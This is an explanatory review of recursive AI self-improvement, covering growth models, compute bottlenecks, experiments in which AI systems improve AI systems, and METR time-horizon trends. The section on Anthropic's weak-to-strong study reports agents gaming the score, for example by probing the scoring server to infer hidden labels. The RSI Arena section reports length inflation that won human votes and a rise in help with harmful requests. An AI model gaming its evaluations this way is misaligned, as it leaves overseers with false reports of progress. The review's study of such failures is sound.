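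This means that r alone doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. In one calculation, Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of published estimates for three areas of AI research. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. But a λ above 1 implies that extra researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

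Eth and Davidson also assume that efficiency follows a power of total effort. They argue that people find easy ideas first and that each idea tends to improve efficiency by some percentage, which together would produce roughly this pattern. Similarly, in industries from shipbuilding to solar panels, costs have fallen by a steady percentage each time total production doubled. But Eth and Davidson describe most of this evidence as speculative or indirect, and say the assumption is one of the more likely places for a mistake that would overturn their conclusions.

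### Compute as a second input

The simple model treats research effort as labour alone, but AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Economists often combine two inputs with the Cobb-Douglas form. If L is labour and K is the compute available for experiments, then:

Effort = L^α × K^(1 − α)

Here α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1. A 1% increase in labour raises effort by about α per cent, at any level of labour. If α is ½, a hundred times as many researchers on the same chips achieve ten times as much. Doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up the work by a factor of 2^α instead of 2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r − α) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1/α. If α is ½, the threshold for r rises from 1 to 2.

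Definitions of r vary, so it is easy to compare an estimate with the wrong threshold. Chan and colleagues count only labour as the input and treat compute as roughly constant. This gives a lower r than counting every input would, but it keeps the threshold at 1.

Under Cobb-Douglas, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. That is doubtful in AI research, where a thousand researchers sharing one chip would spend most of their time waiting. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form is more flexible. It has an extra parameter, σ (sigma), for how easily one input can replace the other. Setting σ to 1 gives Cobb-Douglas, and lower values make each input more dependent on the other. With σ at ½ and equal weights, the form becomes:

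Effort = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/K)

Suppose L and K both start at 1, so effort is 1. Ten times as much labour raises effort to 1.8. A thousand times as much raises it to just under 2, and no amount can raise it above 2. Under Cobb-Douglas with α = ½, the same increases in labour would raise effort to 3.2 and 32.

This ceiling can slow or stop the feedback loop. The next table keeps r at 2, the most explosive case above, and changes only how labour and compute combine.

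| Research effort depends on | First five doublings (months) |
|---|---|
| Labour alone | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1, 1.5 |
| Labour and compute, Cobb-Douglas with α = ½ | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Labour and compute, CES with σ = ½ | 6, 6.7, 8.3, 10.8, 14.7 |

In the CES case, each doubling eventually takes 41% longer than the last, because the work required keeps growing while effort barely grows. A higher r would postpone this slowdown but not prevent it.

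### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

The second table assumes that better software does not allow more experiments on the same chips, but Eth and Davidson think it would. If a better algorithm could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. If efficiency gains multiplied experiments as fast as they multiplied AI researchers, the two inputs would grow together, and it would no longer matter how poorly one substitutes for the other.

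The counterargument is that small experiments may not show what works in the largest models. Developers use efficiency gains to build more capable models, and if researchers have to test ideas at close to the scale of those models, each useful experiment needs about as many chips as before. Chan and colleagues judge from the limited data that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to frontier training runs, but they think it is unclear whether the compute needed does grow this way.

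Researchers might find ways to make progress with less compute. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 accurately from training runs that used less than a thousandth as much compute. Eth and Davidson suggest that a huge AI workforce could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and shift towards improvements that need little compute, such as better instructions for existing models. These methods might work well for some time, but none guarantees that labour can replace compute indefinitely.

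*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two CES models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and the two models gave conflicting answers. This is probably the most important disagreement in the subject that an experiment could settle.

### A condition that researchers can estimate in parts

Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR, working with seven other economists, tried to avoid having to choose a formula for research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. They ask when AI would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or compute. Their condition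 multiplies three elasticities:

Return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the returns parameter, r. In the simple model, a 1% gain in efficiency gives 1% more research effort, so the other two terms multiply to 1 and only r matters. A shortage of compute for experiments would lower the middle term. This approach is useful because researchers can estimate it by measuring how much more research gets finished with a better model, even if they don't fully understand why.

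The estimates are rough. Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency and research inputs to have both tripled each year, which makes the return to research 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into one scale, and this makes the last term about 6.5. The loop would then sustain itself if each extra index point made research at least 15% more productive. To see how close AI is to this threshold, they compare the fourfold uplift that Anthropic staff reported in 2026 with a rise of 16 index points since February 2025, which gives about 9% per point. They believe the fourfold figure is too high.

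So the loop seems too weak at present, but that conclusion depends heavily on the estimates used. The same paper cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. The tenfold figure would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But the return is lower if research inputs are growing faster than the model assumes, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The productivity gain per index point, however, is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

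Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a METR note also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Temporary and narrow accelerations

An acceleration that meets the condition today may not last. If AI can improve only one of two kinds of computation that training requires, the other soon accounts for nearly all the computation, and further improvements to the first make little difference (Amdahl's law). Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary accelerations, or "growth spurts", because AI will almost certainly be better at some parts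 of the research than others.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches will pick the apples there quickly, but its early speed is weak evidence of how much of the tree it will eventually clear.

Progress could also be narrow. The loop only requires AI systems to be good at improving algorithms, and progress on algorithms is easier to check than progress in running a business. AI systems might therefore become able to train their successors while their ability to earn money improves much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities.

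They also include a financial feedback loop, in which more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data that make AI more capable. This loop could accelerate AI progress even if the software loop were too weak to do so on its own, though they expect large economic effects to take longer. It doesn't require AI systems to acquire resources themselves, because the company does the buying.

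### The time round the loop

Most of these equations treat progress as continuous, as if each small improvement immediately helped produce the next. But a better pretraining method helps with research only after someone has trained a model with it. The philosopher Toby Ord analyzed this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). He calls the time each cycle of the loop takes the generation time, and proves that growth has a vertical asymptote only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit.

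If every generation takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year. Each one adds a finite amount, so capability at the end of the year is finite, however large the gains are. An asymptote requires infinitely many generations before some date, which is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

The time each generation takes must also shrink fast enough. If successive generations take 1 month, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no asymptote even if each gain is much larger than the one before. If they take 1 month, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, all of them finish within two months, and adding the same amount each time is enough to produce an asymptote. Shortening the generations therefore matters more for producing an asymptote than increasing the gain from each one.

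Generation time is different from doubling time. Suppose that every generation takes six months and that successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from six months to about three weeks, and capability rises 32,768-fold in two years. This growth is faster than exponential, but it has no vertical asymptote because capability is finite on every date.

Continuous models rarely produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, because this requires a very particular formula. In their standard form, capability A grows at a rate proportional to A raised to some power. A power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and any higher power, even 1.001, gives an asymptote. Ord points out that other equations produce growth between these two. If A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, the result is a double exponential, in which the exponent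 itself grows exponentially. This might happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became a little more productive as the population grew, because they shared their results. Models with separate generations that cannot become arbitrarily short normally produce this kind of growth whenever the gain per generation grows faster than capability.

The shortest possible generation depends on what the AI systems are improving. Ord's examples range from decades for new chip-making technology to months for pretraining to seconds for the software that surrounds a model. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same. Training may not always take months. Eth and Davidson imagine a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, which developers could use to train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Repeating this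 would keep shortening the runs. Ord accepts that this could work for a while, but expects training time to reach some minimum.

He suggests that an explosion might then go through the following phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at roughly a human pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate rises.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and capability grows exponentially at a much faster but steady rate.
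4. Capability approaches a limit set by chips, algorithms or data, and growth levels off.

None of this makes the loop safe. Even if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress each year. For people trying to prepare, how high the growth rate gets in phase 3 matters far more than whether the equation has an asymptote.

### What the quantity measures

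Most of these models describe software efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a set of chips can run. Ord notes that this is strictly a model of an explosion in labour, not in intelligence. Developers could also make each system smarter, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound. Chan and colleagues similarly note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

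The choice of scale can also change the apparent shape of progress. For example, the linear gains in chess that Thorstad cited are gains in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs improved exponentially. The time horizon covers only the kinds of task in the test, so an AI system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on those kinds of task but could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

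### From the models to a date

Nearly all these results start from the day AI takes over the research, and the equations don't determine when that will be. Whitfill says his analysis covers what happens once AI can perfectly substitute for human researchers, and that partial automation is a separate question that also matters. Forecasters have to add assumptions about how quickly automation proceeds. Thomas Kwa did this in February 2026 with a model of only eight parameters, related to the AI Futures Project's model but simpler. METR's *Notes* list Kwa's model as predicting 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

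Eth and Davidson argue that the sooner AI automates the research, the more likely r is still to be above 1, because r should fall as researchers use up the available ideas. On this view, people who expect automation early should also expect a sharper acceleration afterwards than people who expect it late.

If AI takes over the research, the models allow anything from a thousandfold improvement in under two years to a burst that fades within a year. To narrow that range, researchers would need to measure the starting pace, the value of r with the supply of chips held constant, how well labour replaces compute, and the shortest possible generation time. But Ord shows that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from returns measured over a limited period without knowing the true form of the equation, and that small errors matter a great deal near the threshold.

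AI companies could supply much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much of the companies' research spending goes on running AI systems, and Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times. A company could measure how well labour replaces compute by giving randomly chosen teams more of one or the other, though this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

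## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI systems

Most of the models above start from AI systems that can do all the research. Experimenters have so far automated smaller parts of it, by letting an AI system change its own training data, the code around it, the software that trains it or the later stages of another AI model's training. How much each system could improve depended largely on what the experimenters kept fixed.

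### Models that make their own training data

The clearest early successes came from self-play, as in AlphaGo Zero, the Go program Yudkowsky cited against Chollet. It began with random moves, and a training algorithm adjusted its weights to favour the moves its own search had found best. As the program grew stronger, its games became better training data. Programs trained with versions of this method surpassed the best humans at Go and chess. The designers chose the game and the learning algorithm, and the rules of the game determined who won.

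Language models often have no such referee and must judge their own answers. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines 114 self-improvement experiments. In one, a model approved more and more of its own answers while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. Judges built on other models also accepted its wrong answers.

SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, keeps an outside check. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, taught a model to write its own study notes:

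1. The model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it.
2. A fixed procedure trains a copy of the model on those notes.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Further training makes the model more likely to write the kind of notes that led to correct answers.

Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers, and adding the model's first attempts at notes gave 39.7%. After two rounds of practice at writing notes, the figure rose to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. So the model got better at teaching itself, but more rounds added little, and it gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

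In a second experiment, a very small model chose how to transform the examples in a visual puzzle and which training settings to use. Practice raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5% on eight test puzzles the experimenters had picked because they could be solved this way. A configuration designed by people solved all eight. A system could in principle rewrite any part of itself, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out, but SEAL's model controlled only the data and some settings.

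### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for systems like today's, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

The system was a coding agent, a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. It could change this code but not the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, an agent read the logs of its own test attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. A separate program then tested the new version on programming problems and stored it if it could still edit code. The program kept weak versions too, because some later improvements built on versions that had scored worse than their predecessors.

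The agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Many of the useful changes were mundane, such as viewing and replacing part of a file instead of the whole file, or attempting a problem several times and picking the best solution. The changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first version of the agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved version solved 59.5%.

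When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon tapered off, so the self-modification did help. But a run took about two weeks, and the agent could not alter the search procedure. Anthropic notes that newer models have since come close to full marks on SWE-bench. This suggests that better models have mattered more than better code around a fixed model. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates how promising an agent is from how well its descendants perform.

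### Faster code and chips for training

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has improved the software that trains the Gemini models it runs on. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the most promising versions go into the next round of prompts (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). People choose the program and the scoring method.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication, which made one routine in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and simplified a circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip.

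These are real gains in a production system, but they covered only a small part of the loop. Since a 23% speed-up of the routine saved 1% of the total training time, the routine must have taken only about a twentieth of that time, and making it instantaneous would have saved roughly 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

The time saved for engineers may matter more, since optimising such a routine took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The agent had also taken two days to find better rules for managing temporary storage, a job that had previously taken people months. The update reports much wider use, but no larger saving in Gemini's training time.

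### Research papers written by AI

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers, chooses the questions it investigates, whereas people set the questions for AlphaEvolve. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March, describes the system. Given a subfield of machine learning, the system proposes ideas, drops those too close to published work, writes and runs the experiments, and writes the paper.

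Lu and colleagues submitted three papers written by an AI system to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and Lu and colleagues judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. They did not edit the papers, but they selected the most promising outputs at each stage.

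None of the findings were used to improve the AI Scientist itself. Doing so would require a reliable way to judge research quality. The system's automated reviewer matches conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do overall, but it is more likely to accept papers that the conference rejected, so a system trained to satisfy it could be rewarded for weak work. On papers from 2025, it would have accepted about half of those that the conference rejected, while human reviewers in an earlier experiment made that mistake 17% of the time.

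### Anthropic's study of weak supervisors

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study with a more objective score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

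The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The weak model had about half a billion weights and the strong one about four billion. The weak model labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model learned from those labels. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

Gap recovered = (strong model's result − weak model's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

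If the weak model were right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time when trained on correct labels, a method that brought the strong model to 75% would score 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best scored 0.23. The team then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own isolated workspace, with a shared forum and code store. The agents could send predictions to a server that returned the score, but they could not see the correct labels. The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction and no set procedure, and the agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments and read one another's findings. They reached 0.97 after five days and a total of 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

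One of their methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely the weak model is to be wrong about each example. It combines that estimate with the strong model's own prediction to correct the labels, trains the strong model on them, and then uses the trained model to correct the labels again. Some of the other methods were stranger, but the researchers could still understand them. Checking the ideas took the researchers far less time than coming up with them would have.

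The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so the test data guided their search.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new kinds of data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. So at least one of the discoveries worked on more than a single data set.

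A trial at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, went less well. The gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that scored 0.78. They think it failed because the model's own leanings were too weak on the production data to correct the labels, though they tried only the simplest way of measuring those leanings. One quick trial of one idea is weak evidence about the agents' other ideas, but Anthropic concludes that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

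The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The team detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

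Without different starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers did. Salvaggio's worry that copies of one model will converge was justified here, but a vague suggestion from a person was enough to reduce the problem. A prescribed workflow made the results worse because it led agents to run full experiments before they had tested the premise on a small scale.

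People chose the problem because it had a single objective measure of success. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible when each training run takes less than two hours, as it did here, but much less so when testing an idea takes weeks on thousands of chips. The models that the agents improved were small ones made by another company, not Claude itself.

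### Agents that train whole models

Most of the newest experiments have agents run all of post-training, which *Athanor* (2026) describes as the part of the loop that is open to study. As recently as June, *AutoTrainess* (2026) found that even powerful agents struggled to manage training without tools that encoded human expertise.

In autumn 2026, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues) gave ten frontier models the same pretrained 30-billion-weight NVIDIA model to train further. Each agent had six days, 1,000 hours of chip time and $300 for its own running costs. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit. One of them, GLM-5.3, spent seven hours on memory errors and then wrote a training program that ran about seven times faster than the standard one.

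All ten produced working assistants. The best, trained by GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the pretrained model and NVIDIA's finished version across 12 standard tests. In blind comparisons, people rated this assistant and NVIDIA's version about equal once Huang and colleagues had adjusted for the length and formatting of answers.

Progress levelled off quickly. GPT-6 Astra submitted its final model after 43 hours, then kept training for the remaining four days without finding a better one. Extra compute did not reliably help either. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, when its model had correctly answered 59 of 60 questions on a test that Gemini had written. People preferred that model to two others trained with about fifty times as much chip time.

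In a second round, each agent received people's votes on its model and three more days. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's model in the adjusted human ratings, but the median gain on the standard tests was only two points of the original gap. The largest improvement in ratings came from a model whose typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Another model gained a lot while its answers stayed the same length, so length does not explain all of the improvement. The instructions did not mention safety, and one model's score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

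The finished assistants were much weaker than the agents that trained them, so none could have taken over the training. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Lvu (2026) converted human research into 281 tasks for practising model training. Two small models that learned from recorded attempts at such tasks gained 8.74 and 16.87 points on a test of how well agents post-train other models. Training can therefore improve a model's ability to train other models, although a person organised this step.

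### Why the loops level off or stay narrow

| Experiment | What the system could change | What stayed fixed | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Its training data and some settings, and so its weights | The update method | Questions with known answers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | The language model and the search procedure | Coding tests |
| AlphaEvolve | Particular programs and circuits | The choice of problem | Automatic scoring |
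| AI Scientist | The question, the experiments and the paper | Its own model and code | Peer reviewers |
| Anthropic's study | Methods for training a small model | Claude and the problem | A score against hidden labels |
| RSI Arena | Post-training data and methods | The agents and the pretrained model | Standard tests and people's votes |

In most of these experiments, the model doing the improving stayed the same. Once an agent has good tools, its remaining failures come mainly from the model, so changing the tools again helps less. Retraining the model takes a lot of compute. SEAL could test a set of notes in 30 to 45 seconds, but *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) points out that testing one proposal in model development takes a full training run. This creates the shortage of compute for experiments that the economists' models describe. The paper's method uses a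 second model to predict how much each proposal would help, and checks the predictions with a few real runs.

Errors in the scores can also make useless changes look like improvements, even when the system doesn't cheat. Chen and colleagues imagine a system that tests 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. If the errors are independent, the system will keep about four useless changes on average, and the reported score will rise by about 2.5 times the typical error. With a typical error of three percentage points, the score would rise by 7.5 points without any real improvement. This kind of selection probably explains part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's result on Polyglot, where its best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full set.

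Gaming the score makes this worse, and a more capable agent can find more ways to do it, but it is not inevitable. Huang and colleagues named no target test and warned agents that cheating would earn a score of zero. Two of their agents found test questions in their own training data and removed them without being told to look. Human judges are harder to game in some ways, but voters in *RSI Arena* favoured longer answers. A loop meant to improve general ability needs a way to measure it, and nobody has a measure that is both easy to run and hard to exploit.

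### What an open-ended loop would look like

A rising score does not show that a system has become better at making improvements, because the system might have reached a point where improvement is easier. Chen and colleagues recommend a "swap test", in which an earlier and a later version of the improver start from the same system with the same budget, and independent tests compare what they produce. Of 26 studies that claimed to have made a better improver, only four ran this comparison. The field is very new, and more than half of the 173 papers in their search had appeared since the start of September 2026.

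The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with an unchanging agent shows that self-modification helped over a whole run, but not that the last agent was better than the first at improving the same piece of code. Lvu's experiment comes closer to testing this, because it measures how well a model trains other models before and after practice. However, it covers only one step, and the earlier model did not create the later one by itself.

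Evidence of an open-ended loop would need many such steps. Suppose an agent trained a successor at least as capable as itself. Given the same pretrained model and the same amount of compute, the successor should produce a better result than the agent, and its own successor should do better again. The evidence would be hard to dismiss if the gains did not shrink over, for example, five generations and held up in repeated runs on tests that had played no part in training. The experimenters would have to count all the compute used, since steadily larger budgets could produce the same pattern, and keep people from supplying new ideas between generations.

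Such an experiment would also help estimate the returns parameter. A small version is already affordable, since *RSI Arena* ran on 64 chips. But improvement in a loop among small models could level off for reasons that do not apply to large ones, and only a few AI companies have enough compute to repeat the test with frontier models.

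## Tests of research ability and the trend in task length

Nobody has yet shown an open-ended loop with frontier models, so forecasters rely on tests of the separate skills it would require, such as finishing long tasks, speeding up code and choosing what to try next. Their most common measure is METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then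 fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. If the same curve held at higher reliability, the 95% horizon would be about four minutes. Length is only part of what makes a task hard for AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

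A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

### From four minutes to a working week

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
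| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3, while a four-month one multiplies it by 8.

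The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that METR published on 20 November. The Information's account of the update, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The estimated pace depends partly on the starting model. The increase in task length from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Mythos Preview implies a doubling every three months. But Opus 3 was no better on this measure than GPT-4 had been a year earlier, and starting from GPT-4 gives a doubling time of about four and a half months.

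*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, links the faster pace to the growth of reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that share fiftyfold, but only once. The post therefore predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no sign of this slowdown yet. Others expect the trend to speed up further. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the common view that a system with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks lasting several weeks should also manage tasks lasting several months.

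### How much the measurements can bear

A doubling in task length may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration. This can't explain the pace since then, because the leading models of 2025 were already past that range.

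METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. An error of that size would shift a forecast date by about five months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one. The doubling time could also change if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

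The more serious problem in 2026 was that METR ran out of hard tasks. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Ajeya Cotra pointed out in March that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in this range at least some of the time. The interval around the 12-hour estimate for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable.

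The November update added much longer tasks, but these are hard to make. In replies to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR staff said that timing people on the existing tasks had already taken several researcher-years. One newer set of tasks, built with Epoch AI, was partly solved before it was finished. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained, so a long task that a program can score is less typical of real work than a short one. One reply suggested that METR might soon be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether an AI's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

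### Extrapolating to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours. Getting there from 16 hours takes log₂(167 ÷ 16), or about 3.4, doublings. Starting from March 2026, those doublings take 13 or 14 months at four months each and almost two years at seven months each. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's interval.

| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
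|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | August 2027 | September 2028 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | September 2026 | February 2027 |

The earliest date has passed, and at that point the best public models could do tasks about a week long. Extrapolating from 40 hours in November 2026 gives mid-2027 if task length keeps doubling at its most recent pace, and early 2028 if it doubles every seven months. These dates are close to the middle row, so the newer measurement supports the central estimate.

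These dates all assume a 50% success rate. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of one hour at 80% reliability, compared with 14 hours at 50% (METR's estimate before a correction). Going from one hour to 167 hours would take 7.4 doublings, ending in summer 2028 if each takes four months and in mid-2030 if each takes seven. Requiring 80% reliability therefore delays the date by more than a year, even at the faster pace.

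That may be too pessimistic, because the curve seems to fit Opus 4.6 poorly. By Todd's two figures, the model should succeed on 79% to 89% of tasks that take 16 minutes to 1.1 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* reports that it succeeded on 94% of them. The true 80% horizon was probably longer than an hour.

### Why a month-long task is not a research programme

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear definition of success. The people it times know nothing about the project beforehand, so a 167-hour task is closer to what a new contractor could do in a month than to what someone with years on a research team could do. A research programme also lacks such instructions. Its leaders have to decide what to find out, notice when a result makes the original plan pointless, and persuade other people to give them chips.

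A commenter on Todd's article gives a good reason to doubt that skill at long tasks automatically brings this ability. Being able to deliver a major feature in a few weeks doesn't make a junior programmer as good as a senior one at guiding a million-line project over several years. The senior programmer's advantage isn't only stamina, so the time horizon can't be all that matters.

Automatic scoring also makes AI systems look better than they are. METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written bug fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench. The maintainers would have rejected about half.

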